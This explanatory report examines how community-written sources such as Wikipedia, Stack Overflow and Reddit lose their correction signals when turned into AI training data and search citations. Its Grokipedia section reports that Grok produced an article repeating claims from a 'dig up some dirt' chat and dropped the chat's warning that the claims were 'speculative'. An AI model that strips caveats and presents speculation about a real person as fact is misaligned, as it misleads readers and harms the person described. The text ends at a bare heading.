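Web pages may be cut into passages because models can process only a limited amount of text at once and search systems often work with short excerpts. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) mentions a collection of 100-word passages. If a forum thread begins with a false claim and the correction comes 400 words later, no passage of that length contains both. To get whole documents, *Cite Pretrain* used the information stored with each passage to find its source page. Without that information, the correction may still be in the collection, but nothing connects it to the claim.

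### Telling hoaxes from real articles

Losing these signals matters only if they carry information that the text doesn't. Hoaxes are a good test of this, because a skilled hoaxer tries to make the text look normal.

Kumar and colleagues took 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They chose 64 real articles of similar length and appearance, and made 320 pairs of one hoax and one real article. Ten people judged each pair, without searching the web or following links, and picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

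A program that also used links and the creator's record chose correctly for 86% of the same pairs. Its accuracy fell to 47% when it had only features of the article's appearance, such as length and number of links, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had matched the articles on those features. The experiment shows that an article's background can expose a hoax that its appearance doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that text is useless for finding hoaxes, because the program didn't read the articles for meaning, as the human judges could. A current language model might do better than those judges did.

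The background differs in several ways:

| | Real articles | Hoaxes that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Creator had registered within the past hour | About 3% | 25% |
| First mention in another article came less than an hour before creation | Under 5% | 24% |
| An anonymous user added that first mention | 19% | 45% |
| Words left after removing markup (average share) | 58% | 71% |
| Length of the plain text (median) | 71 words | 134 words |

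The second and third rows suggest that some hoaxers planted a reference elsewhere on Wikipedia just before creating the hoax article. A plain-text snapshot keeps that reference, which seems to offer independent support, but omits when it was added and which account added it.

The last two rows show how text extraction can favour a hoax. Real articles lose a larger share of their words because they contain more links, references and other markup. After extraction, a typical successful hoax is nearly twice as long as a real article. People in the experiment tended to suspect the shorter article, which was a mistake for these pairs.

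Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke compared text and edit history directly in *HOAXPEDIA* (2024). They collected 311 hoaxes and about 30,000 real articles on similar subjects, then trained programs to tell them apart. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged articles that are hoaxes with the share of hoaxes the program flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used | 2 real articles per hoax | 10 per hoax | 100 per hoax |
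|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only (RoBERTa-large) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Full text (RoBERTa-large) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Dates of edits only | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Using edit dates worked slightly better than using RoBERTa-large, the best text model, at every ratio. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke could obtain edit dates for only 164 of the 311 hoaxes, so the programs had different test sets. The text models' test set also had only about 62 hoaxes, so a gap of 0.01 could come from a single article.

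The edit dates also partly reveal which articles are hoaxes. Many hoaxes had a burst of edits just before they were removed, which the researchers attribute to their discovery and the debate over deleting them. The edits then stop, while people continue to edit real articles. The program used the months of the edits, so it may often have detected that Wikipedia's editors had already found the hoax.

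Kumar and colleagues' experiment mostly avoids this problem, because the data on the creator and on earlier mentions date from before the article existed. Their program found overlooked hoaxes, including an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur, Steve Moertel, that had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years.

### Copied code without its fixes

Programmers who copy code from Stack Overflow face much the same problem as AI developers, since later corrections don't reach the copy. To measure how often this happens, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for every version of 1.5 million snippets that users had edited at least once by the end of 2020 (*Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*).

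They found 2,405 outdated versions of copied Stack Overflow snippets in 2,109 projects, or 18% of the projects they searched. They also searched the projects' histories for cases where a programmer had replaced a copied snippet with a newer version from Stack Overflow, and found none.

Most of the missed edits were harmless. The researchers searched comments and edit messages for signs of a security problem or bug, then checked the results by hand. They confirmed fixes in 26 posts that were missing from 43 projects. One of these projects was Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search system. Its programmers added a snippet in January 2012 that could let an attacker read confidential data. A Stack Overflow user corrected the original snippet in March 2021.

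The 43 projects are only 2% of those with outdated code, but the true number is probably higher. The search missed problems that nobody had discussed, and the researchers discarded many possible matches to keep the hand checks manageable. But they inferred copying from similar code that appeared on Stack Overflow first, and some programmers may have taken the same code from a third source.

The timing shows how much a better copy could have helped. In 29 cases, someone had posted a comment warning about the copied code.

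| | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copied before the first warning | 17 | 1,060 days from copying to warning |
| Copied after the first warning | 12 | 495 days from warning to copying |

In the 12 later cases, copying the comments along with the code would have preserved the warning. In the other 17, the warning had not been posted yet, so only a later visit to the page would have revealed it. A training snapshot that includes every comment will likewise miss warnings posted after it is taken. The average of 1,060 days has a margin of error of 506 days either way.

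Jallow and colleagues reported the problems to the maintainers of all 43 projects, and 33 of the projects fixed them. Old copies can also affect language models, because AI developers train on GitHub code as well as Stack Overflow. A model may learn the faulty version from GitHub even if the Stack Overflow answer in its training data is up to date.

### How much a reply can change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how evidence changes the odds that a claim is right. The odds are the probability that the claim is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

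odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is right ÷ chance of it if the claim is wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer is 70% likely to be right, and that informed readers object to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

- **Before reading the replies:** the odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33.
- **With an objection:** the odds become 2.33 × (0.05 ÷ 0.40) = 0.29, which is a probability of about 23%.
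- **Without an objection:** the odds become 2.33 × (0.95 ÷ 0.60) = 3.69, or about 79%.
- **With the replies deleted:** there is no new evidence, so the probability stays at 70%.

The same numbers applied to 1,000 answers give:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an objection | 35 | 120 | 23% |
| Answers without one | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| All answers, replies deleted | 700 | 300 | 70% |

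Without the replies, someone can still correctly say that 70% of the answers are right, but can no longer identify the 155 that are probably wrong. Excluding them would reduce the share of wrong answers from 30% to 21%.

It is worse to mistake deleted replies for an absence of replies. A reader who sees a page stripped of its replies and assumes nobody objected would put every answer at 79%, including the 155 that should be at 23%. Developers can prevent this by recording whether they removed the replies.

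Even if a page really had no objections, that means little if few people read it. If a tenth as many readers object, the rates fall to 4% for wrong answers and 0.5% for right ones, and the absence of an objection raises the probability that an answer is right only from 70% to about 71%. The value of an objection also depends on who makes it. If readers object to 20% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, an objection lowers the probability only from 70% to 64%.

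The same calculation works for other signals. In the hoax data, accounts less than an hour old created 25% of successful hoaxes and 3% of real articles, a ratio of about eight to one. If one new article in 100 were such a hoax (an invented rate), knowing only that the creator's account was this new would raise the probability of a hoax from 1% to about 8%. That would justify checking the article but not deleting it.

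### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025. Its AI system, Grok, writes the articles or adapts them from community-written text. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly all of Grokipedia's roughly 885,000 entries with Wikipedia.

They found that 56% of the entries carried a notice saying that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. These entries had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, on a measure where 1 means identical. The others averaged 0.77, and some of them also contained passages copied word for word. The entry on an Indian power station had no notice but repeated a grammatical error from Wikipedia's article, "Commissioned on 1996". If a Wikipedia editor fixes the error, the copy may not change.

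Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent reverts. Readers can look up those reverts on Wikipedia to see what editors disagreed about, but Grokipedia presents one finished text. Grokipedia entries with the Wikipedia notice do have a public log of Grok's changes, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, but entries without the notice, which differ most from Wikipedia, don't.

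Rewriting also changed the sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of publications whose reliability they have often discussed, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare citations:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

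A list by Wikipedia's own editors naturally favours Wikipedia, and it covers only a minority of the citations. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, though the study was independent of it. But ratings from outside Wikipedia also favoured Wikipedia. Higher-rated sites received 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

Studies differ on whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia draws more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted individual citations by type and found that the academic share was about 2.7 times as high in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia. The second method better measures how much each encyclopedia relies on research, because the top 100 sites account for less than a third of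 all citations and counting sites doesn't show how often each one is cited.

A source's warning can get lost when an article cites it, as happened in Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user of X had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok's long answer included a warning that some of it was "speculative". The article repeats a claim from that conversation and cites the conversation as a source, but leaves out the warning. Triedman and Mantzarlis found about 1,050 citations of shared Grok conversations.

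Grokipedia's readers can't edit articles themselves, but they can propose changes for Grok to accept or reject. In 2026 this process stopped for months. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* reports on an analysis of 225,496 proposals, which found none that Grok had accepted or rejected after 24 April. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reports that the analysts' own proposal, to add that SpaceX had gone public in June, stayed "in review". Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reports that Grok later began reviewing articles again. Wikipedia's bots have also broken down, but its volunteers could still make corrections while the bots were down.

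None of these comparisons measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors but thought Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details. The figures may also be out of date. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that earlier studies all used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2.

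### Reasons to strip pages

Developers have good reasons to remove much of this material, the first being noise. Most edits don't correct a fact, and training data that included every saved version of a page would contain the vandalism as well as the repairs. Talk pages contain claims that editors rejected, and a model could learn those claims without learning that they were rejected.

Plain text works well enough for many purposes. Comma performed about as well as older models of the same size trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text. But the tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they don't show whether keeping more correction signals would have made Comma better at recognising doubtful claims.

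Privacy is another reason to leave out information about authors. The creator's record was among the most useful clues to a hoax, but using it means tracking what a person has written over several years. The hoax data identified anonymous editors by their IP addresses, which can reveal a rough location. People who ask for medical advice on a forum may not expect an AI company to keep their names beside their questions. A developer can reduce the risk by storing only a summary, such as an account's age and number of edits, although a detailed summary may still identify someone.

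The storage and computing time a developer needs depend on which signals the developer keeps. The full edit history that Kumar and colleagues searched came to 11 terabytes of text by 2016. The latest versions of pages from all the English-language Wikimedia wikis in the Common Pile took up 90.5 gigabytes before filtering, less than a hundredth as much. Tracing copies also takes a lot of computing time. Jallow and colleagues needed about 17 weeks on four powerful servers to match Stack Overflow snippets with GitHub code.

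Other signals, such as a date, a score, a count of recent reverts or a mark for a disputed sentence, need only a few characters each. Developers can keep them out of the prose a model reads by storing them separately, and can decide later whether to use them in training.

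## Weighting community text in model training

Plain text keeps few signs of correction, so developers usually decide how much they trust a source as a whole and use that to set how often its text appears in training.

### Sampling weights

A sampling weight compares how much a model reads of a source with how much of that source there is:

weight = share of the training tokens ÷ share of the corpus

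A source with a weight of 1 appears in training in proportion to its size in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes. A weight of 3 makes the source appear three times as often.

Kandpal and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate the weights for Comma. Their corpus was 1,838 gigabytes after filtering. The English-language Wikimedia wikis made up 57.4 gigabytes of this, or 3.1%, but supplied 8.6% of the training tokens, so their weight was 8.6 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.8.

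| Source | Share of corpus | Share of training tokens | Times read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia wikis | 3.1% | 8.6% | 6 | 2.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 4.9% | 13.5% | 6 | 2.8 |
| Other wikis | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4 | 1.8 |
| US patents | 36.0% | 4.1% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In the main stage of training, Comma's developers trained the model on community-written text six times, the most they allowed for any source. They did the same with open-access research papers and openly licensed web pages, so they favoured community-written text over patents but not over science.

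They based these weights partly on experiments. For each large source, they trained a small model on that source alone and tested its general knowledge and common sense. They then raised or lowered the weights by judgement. A program that chooses weights automatically did no better. A source scores higher on knowledge tests if it contains correct facts, but the tests don't measure how many false ones a model has also learned from it.

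The exact weights may have little effect on scores in such tests. In an alternative run, a model trained on about a quarter more Wikimedia text and a quarter less Stack Exchange text averaged 53.5 instead of 53.6. Other settings also differed between the two runs, so this is weak evidence.

A token share also measures exposure, which differs somewhat from influence. In one experiment in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), half of the sampled text was nominally mathematics. The training software ignored some tokens when it calculated the model's errors, and mathematics made up only 43.6% of the tokens it used.

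### From GPT-3 to the recipes of 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of its much larger collection of ordinary web pages, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix, about five times its 0.6% share of the corpus. The researchers gave extra weight to sources they considered better, and accepted that the model might memorise some of the repeated text. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's researchers tried seven mixtures for Gopher but kept Wikipedia at 2% in all of them, so they could not tell from these tests whether 2% was a good choice.

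Wikipedia can't keep such a large share as training runs grow. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives the arithmetic for a small source:

times read = share of the mix × total training tokens ÷ size of the source

Olmo 3, an openly documented model, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage. Its copy of Wikipedia and Wikibooks contains 3.69 billion tokens. To give that text the 3% share that Wikipedia had in GPT-3's training mix, the developers would have had to repeat it about 48 times, but they avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

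*Olmo 3* (2025), *K2-V2* (2025) and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describe very different choices from Comma's:

| Model | Wikipedia's share of pre-training | Stack Exchange's share |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, June 2025 | 8.6%, including its sister wikis | 13.5% |
| Olmo 3, December 2025 | 0.04%, including Wikibooks | No separate source |
| K2-V2, December 2025 | 0.9%, plus 0.9% from a set called Wikipedia-Extended | 0.5% |
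| OPEN-1B, September 2026 | No separate source | No separate source |

These shares don't count any pages from the same sites that are in the general web data. Comma's shares are high partly because its developers used only openly licensed text, which excludes most of the web.

Olmo 3's training mix gave Wikipedia and Wikibooks a weight of about 1.1. Its copy of them dates from March 2023, so it lacks later corrections, although the general web data runs to the end of 2024. The developers chose the mix by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would score best. But each small model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia and Wikibooks would have supplied about 1.2 million at their natural share. Experiments that small could hardly have detected whether more Wikipedia would help.

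K2-V2's developers repeated web documents according to how many duplicates they found, up to ten times for a document with more than 1,000 copies. They chose the number of repeats by judgement after some small experiments. Having many copies is a doubtful sign of accuracy, since insecure code on Stack Overflow had more near-duplicates than secure code. OPEN-1B's developers weighted each of their four sources by size.

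Olmo 3's shorter second stage of training includes Reddit posts and comments rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The developers picked forums on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini to do the rewriting. These questions made up 5.9% of the second stage. Reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia passages made up another 3.0%, or about 3 billion tokens, which is more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the first stage.

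The developers tested both sets. When the Reddit questions made up half of a 10-billion-token training run, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than after a run on web pages alone. The Wikipedia questions added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests. Practice with the question format could explain part of both gains. If a Reddit comment is wrong and the chatbot rewriting it doesn't correct it, the model learns the mistake as the correct answer to a quiz, a risk these tests don't measure.

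### Quality filters based on community approval

Communities also influence training through the pages they approve of elsewhere on the web. OpenAI's WebText collections contain pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (points from votes). The second version had 20.3 million documents, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It supplied 22% of GPT-3's training mix, seven times as much as Wikipedia. A post needs very few votes to reach 3 karma, and the voters may have liked the page because it was funny.

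OpenAI also filtered GPT-3's other web pages by their similarity to collections it considered good. Developers usually do this with a classifier, a program that learns to tell good examples from ordinary pages and then scores the rest. Google took its good examples for PaLM from Wikipedia, books and selected websites, according to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). Meta trained a classifier for LLaMA (2023) to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites.

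More recent filters favour popular explanations. Olmo 3's developers followed an earlier open dataset, DCLM, in training a quality classifier with answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, chatbot conversations and instructions as examples of good text. The classifier's scores helped determine how often each web page appeared in the training data. In one example from the paper, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. Web pages supplied 76% of Olmo 3's first-stage tokens, so the forum probably influenced the model more than the 0.04% of tokens that came directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

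All these classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles their training examples. A confident, clearly written page about a false cure may resemble a good forum explanation more closely than a terse but correct table of drug doses does. Some developers instead score pages for educational value, which doesn't check the facts either. OPEN-1B's developers kept pages from one of their web sources only if they scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, which removed about three-quarters of the pages from that source.

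Researchers have occasionally compared filter scores with accuracy. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter like GPT-3's to about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The filter's scores didn't separate the two groups. Outlet ratings are a rough measure, since an unreliable outlet also publishes true stories, but a filter that detected accuracy should have shown some difference.

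Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the DCLM classifier to select the top 70% of a web collection that the same classifier had already filtered once. A model trained on the selected pages scored 37.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for a model trained without the extra selection. They ran each experiment once and used at most 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.5 points. The 2.6-point gain could easily be due to chance.

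Developers can also filter for accuracy directly by asking an AI model to judge each document, but its judgements can change greatly with the wording of the instructions. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), GPT-4o checked the same 200 pieces of pre-training text under four differently worded instructions. It labelled 39.5% of them definitely false under one wording and 1.5% under another. Until a developer has compared the model's labels with those of people who check sources, a filter built on them could discard a large share of accurate text or keep almost all of the false text.

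### Web addresses before the text

Metadata conditioning places the source of each document, such as its web address, before the text during training. In principle, a model could then learn which sites' pages tend to agree with the rest of its training data.

Gao and colleagues put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model learned to predict the document but not the name. For the last 10% they left the names out, because a model that had always seen them did much worse without them.

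A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with site names (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the site names reduced the data needed by a third. With site names, the TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. But the ordinary model reached 37.8% with the extra 80 billion tokens, which suggests that most of the gain, if it is real, came from faster learning in general and little came from any knowledge of which sites are reliable.

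Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of metadata using models of similar size. Only the full web address sped up training. Neither an educational quality score nor a label for the topic and format helped, and adding the quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit.

| Information before the text | Average score, no examples in the prompt | Average score, five examples |
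|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |

The address therefore helped only when the prompt contained worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers a likely reason, based on artificial data. A model that always gets a label during training can rely on it instead of inferring the kind of document from the text, so it does worse when later given only a short text without a label.

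Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. They used different data, models and testing software, so the method may work only under some conditions.

These experiments raise doubts about whether the models learned anything about reliability. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source. A model could still learn from these groups that one source is more accurate than another, but it might equally learn only that a source has a certain style.

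Web addresses in a prompt have a large effect on style. Gao and colleagues' model scored 7.3 points higher on a common-sense test when the address before the question was factmonster.com, a real trivia site, than when it was the forum 4chan's. The average score over ten tests also rose by half a point when the researchers put invented addresses before the questions, such as www.factquizmaster.com for one test. The model can't have learned that an invented site is reliable, so it must have been reacting to the words in the address.

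Fan and colleagues give an example of a web address changing the style of a model's answer without making it more accurate. They conditioned the model on a medical news site's address and had it complete the phrase "Paris is known for". It described Paris as the home of several great medical discoveries, including insulin and X-rays, but insulin was discovered in Canada and X-rays in Germany.

Labeling documents by reliability might work better than labeling them by web address. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who added a special token to the credible documents in an artificial dataset and found that it helped. But Allen-Zhu and Li knew which documents were credible. A developer working with Wikipedia or Reddit would have to estimate credibility from correction signals, and none of the conditioning experiments described here used such signals.

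### Votes as preference data

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues used votes to train preference models, which give a text a number for how good it is. From each Stack Exchange question, they took two answers with different training scores, calculated as follows:

training score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

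An answer with a negative vote total gets −1. The logarithm means that each extra point takes about twice as many votes as the last. Some invented answers show the effect:

| Votes | Accepted | log₂(1 + votes) | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 2.0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 12 | No | 3.7 | 4 |
| 20 | No | 4.4 | 4 |
| 400 | No | 8.6 | 9 |

The answers with 12 and 20 votes tie, so they never form a pair. The scoring sensibly ignores many small differences in votes, which may reflect an early upvote or a place higher on the page. Larger differences still count, whatever caused them. The insecure Java answers that Fischer and colleagues studied averaged 14 votes and the secure ones 5, which give training scores of 4 and 3. A pair with those votes would teach the model to prefer the insecure answer, unless the asker had accepted only the secure one, which would make the scores equal.

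For each pair, training reduces this quantity, where r is the number that the model gives each text:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

If the model gives both texts the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better text scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula doesn't include the reason one text was labelled better, so a joke that was preferred to a dull but correct answer counts as much as a correction that was preferred to a mistake.

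Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million comparison pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. In each Reddit pair, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. They used only Reddit forums they considered good, including AskHistorians but also Showerthoughts and WritingPrompts, where people vote mainly for wit or storytelling.

Training on community data made the larger models better at learning new preferences from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The researchers tested this on choosing between summaries, predicting how everyday scenes continue, and moral judgements. None of these tests measures truthfulness. The training helped more when the researchers replaced each ranking with "good" and "bad" labels. The researchers suspect that models have to unlearn a detailed ranking before they can apply a different standard.

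Another experiment in the same paper suggests that training on comparisons may help models less with judging correctness than with judging relative quality. The researchers trained models to pick working code, using automatic tests to decide which samples were correct. Models trained on pairs of correct and incorrect code did about as well as models trained only to imitate the correct code. Training on pairs had a clear advantage on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as choosing a summary.

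The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which also comes from Reddit, adds the requirement that the higher-scoring comment in each pair was posted later. Its higher score therefore can't be the result of having been posted earlier.

Keeping only pairs in which the later comment scored higher removes just one source of bias. Readers can still prefer a late comment because it is funny or tells them what they want to hear. The rule also discards pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was right. Since the later comment wins every remaining pair, a model could learn to favour features typical of late comments. A developer could check for this by testing the trained model on pairs in which the earlier comment is known to be the correct one.

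### Edits and reverts

A wiki edit offers a more direct comparison than votes, because the versions before and after the edit are usually almost identical. If an editor changes only a date, the date must be the reason for preferring the new version.

Askell and colleagues made 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that editors had described in comments as reverting suspected vandalism. They used only the sections that had changed and labelled the restored version as better. Training on this data alone helped models learn new preferences in tests of summaries, everyday scenes and moral judgement. The researchers didn't test whether it made the models more truthful.

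The 1.4 million pairs of damaged and restored Wikipedia text that Askell and colleagues used for training may not have taught their models much about facts. When Priedhorsky and colleagues classified damage to Wikipedia, misinformation made up only about a fifth of the incidents. If the same share applied here, roughly 280,000 of the pairs would contrast a false statement with a true one. In most of the others, a model could pick the better version by noticing obscenities, nonsense or missing text. Askell and colleagues also removed the citations, so a model couldn't learn to prefer a version because it had a source.

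A model would probably learn more about accuracy from edits that correct honest mistakes. A developer could look for edit comments that mention a wrong date or a new source, keep only corrections that have survived for a year, and have people check a sample. The check matters because an edit shows only that someone preferred the new version. Editors can replace a correct fact with a wrong one, as one did in the article on the red-billed quelea.

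Developers can also use edits without training on pairs, by keeping the newest version of a page. When Olmo 3's developers found near-identical web pages, they kept the one that the archive had collected most recently. This favours corrected text and takes almost no extra work, although the newest copy may come from another site that copied the text before it was corrected.

### The missing comparison

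None of the studies cited here compared models trained on the same community-written text with and without its correction signals by counting how many of the site's known mistakes each model repeated. The closest approach was conditioning on a site's web address, which is the same for its best and worst pages.

Such an experiment could use Stack Overflow answers that a commenter has called obsolete. One model would train on the answers without their comments, scores or dates, and another would train on the answers with them. A third would train on the same answers with comments, scores and dates taken from unrelated answers, to show whether any benefit comes from the information or only from the extra text. The researchers would then ask all three models how to do the tasks the answers address and count how often each model recommended the obsolete method.

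*Beyond Data Schedule* describes a suitable way to keep the rest of the training the same. Every model in a comparison is trained on one fixed stream of text, in the same order. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which shows that a university group can afford runs of a useful size.

The test would need many questions to detect a modest effect. Suppose the model without the signals recommends the obsolete method 30% of the time and the model with them 27% (both figures invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 3,500 questions per model, or fewer if they compared the models question by question. Zhang and colleagues found 52,177 answers with such a comment, about three-quarters of them genuine, so there would be enough material even after discarding unsuitable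 cases.

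## How AI systems use community sources when they answer

Community-written text can get into a chatbot's answers through training or through web search, when the chatbot bases its answer on the pages it finds. Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity when they search the web. A wrong forum post can therefore affect an answer even if it was never in the model's training data.

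### How often AI systems cite community sites

Researchers report how often AI systems cite a site either as its share of all cited links or as the share of answers that link to it at least once. If every answer cited eight pages and one of them was from Wikipedia, Wikipedia would have 12.5% of the links but appear in 100% of the answers.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* repeated the Google searches that 900 US adults had made in March 2025 and recorded up to three links from each AI Overview. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources and together supplied 15% of the links. The Decoder puts Reddit's share in Pew's data at about 5%.

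A year later, Reddit's share was much smaller in a different set of searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Wikipedia supplied 4.4% of the links in the resulting AI Overviews and Reddit 0.9%. About half of the trending searches were about sports, while Pew's were whatever people happened to look up, so the smaller share doesn't show that Google had cut back on Reddit.

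Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of the links, and Reddit had 1.6%. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 12% of the cited Reddit pages as machine-written, compared with 1.3% of the Wikipedia pages. Some of the community text these systems cite may therefore have been written by AI.

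*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead counted how many questions got an answer with at least one link to a given site. The questions were 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics.

| System | Queries with a link to Wikipedia | Queries with a link to Reddit | Social media and forums, share of cited domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 81% | 42% | 13.4% |
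| Google AI Overviews | 28% | 7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with web search | 49% | Not reported | 0.1% |
| Perplexity search with Grok | 58% | Not reported | 0.0% |

The 28% Wikipedia figure for AI Overviews looks low partly because Google showed an overview for only 57.8% of the queries. If the 28% is a share of all queries, as the study's other averages suggest, about 48% of the overviews cited Wikipedia, almost the same as for GPT-4o-mini. The gap in forum links is much larger and seems to reflect a real difference between the systems.

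The queries were mostly factual questions from around 2018, which suit an encyclopedia better than a forum. But OpenAI's models rarely cited Reddit even on questions people had asked there. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, turned Reddit posts asking for advice or support into short search queries. Only 18 of 4,932 citations by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 (0.4%) went to Reddit. Newer models may behave differently.

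How often AI systems cite community sources also varies by topic. In Huang and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini cited Wikipedia for 35% of business questions and 74% of music questions. AI Overviews cited the question-and-answer site Quora for up to 21% of religion questions, compared with 8% overall.

Xu and colleagues report how the share of links varied by topic for a broader group of sites with little editorial control, which includes Reddit and Quora but not Wikipedia. These sites supplied 9.3% of the links on climate, 10.7% on health and 28.9% on beauty and fashion. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram accounted for about nine-tenths of the group's links, so the figures are weak evidence about forums. The beauty and fashion figure also comes from only 52 links.

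A site's share of AI citations can change from one day to the next. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 14,212 queries. The AI systems' sources varied more than the ordinary results did, both between repeated runs and after small changes in wording. The three systems also cited largely different pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) puts their average overlap below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

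### Cited pages that contribute little

A link to a page doesn't show how much of the answer came from it. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues split the answers to 1,100 queries per system into atomic facts, about 15 or 16 per answer. A language model then estimated the probability that each cited page supported each fact.

In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer, while Wikipedia pages scored 5 points above it. In Perplexity's answers, Wikipedia pages scored 10 points above average. Citation counts therefore probably overstate forums' contribution to AI Overviews and understate Wikipedia's.

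The method could partly explain the forum pages' low scores. The researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, which favours long pages because they have more passages to match. Short pages also scored badly, but their gap in AI Overviews fell from 22 points to 1 when the researchers averaged over passages in a smaller sample. If the forum pages were short, the method would have lowered their scores too.

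Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search, summarises posts and comments from across the site. Goyal and colleagues gave it 10,000 queries, three times each, and compared its answers with the full discussions it had drawn on. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the original post. This could leave out corrections, because people usually correct a comment by replying beneath it. Favouring prominent comments also carries over any biases in the votes that made them prominent.

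The summaries also contained much less first-person language than the comments. In a hypothetical example, "This cream cleared up my rash" might become "use this cream". The second version no longer shows that the advice comes from one person's experience, which a reader would need to know to judge it.

### Glue on pizza

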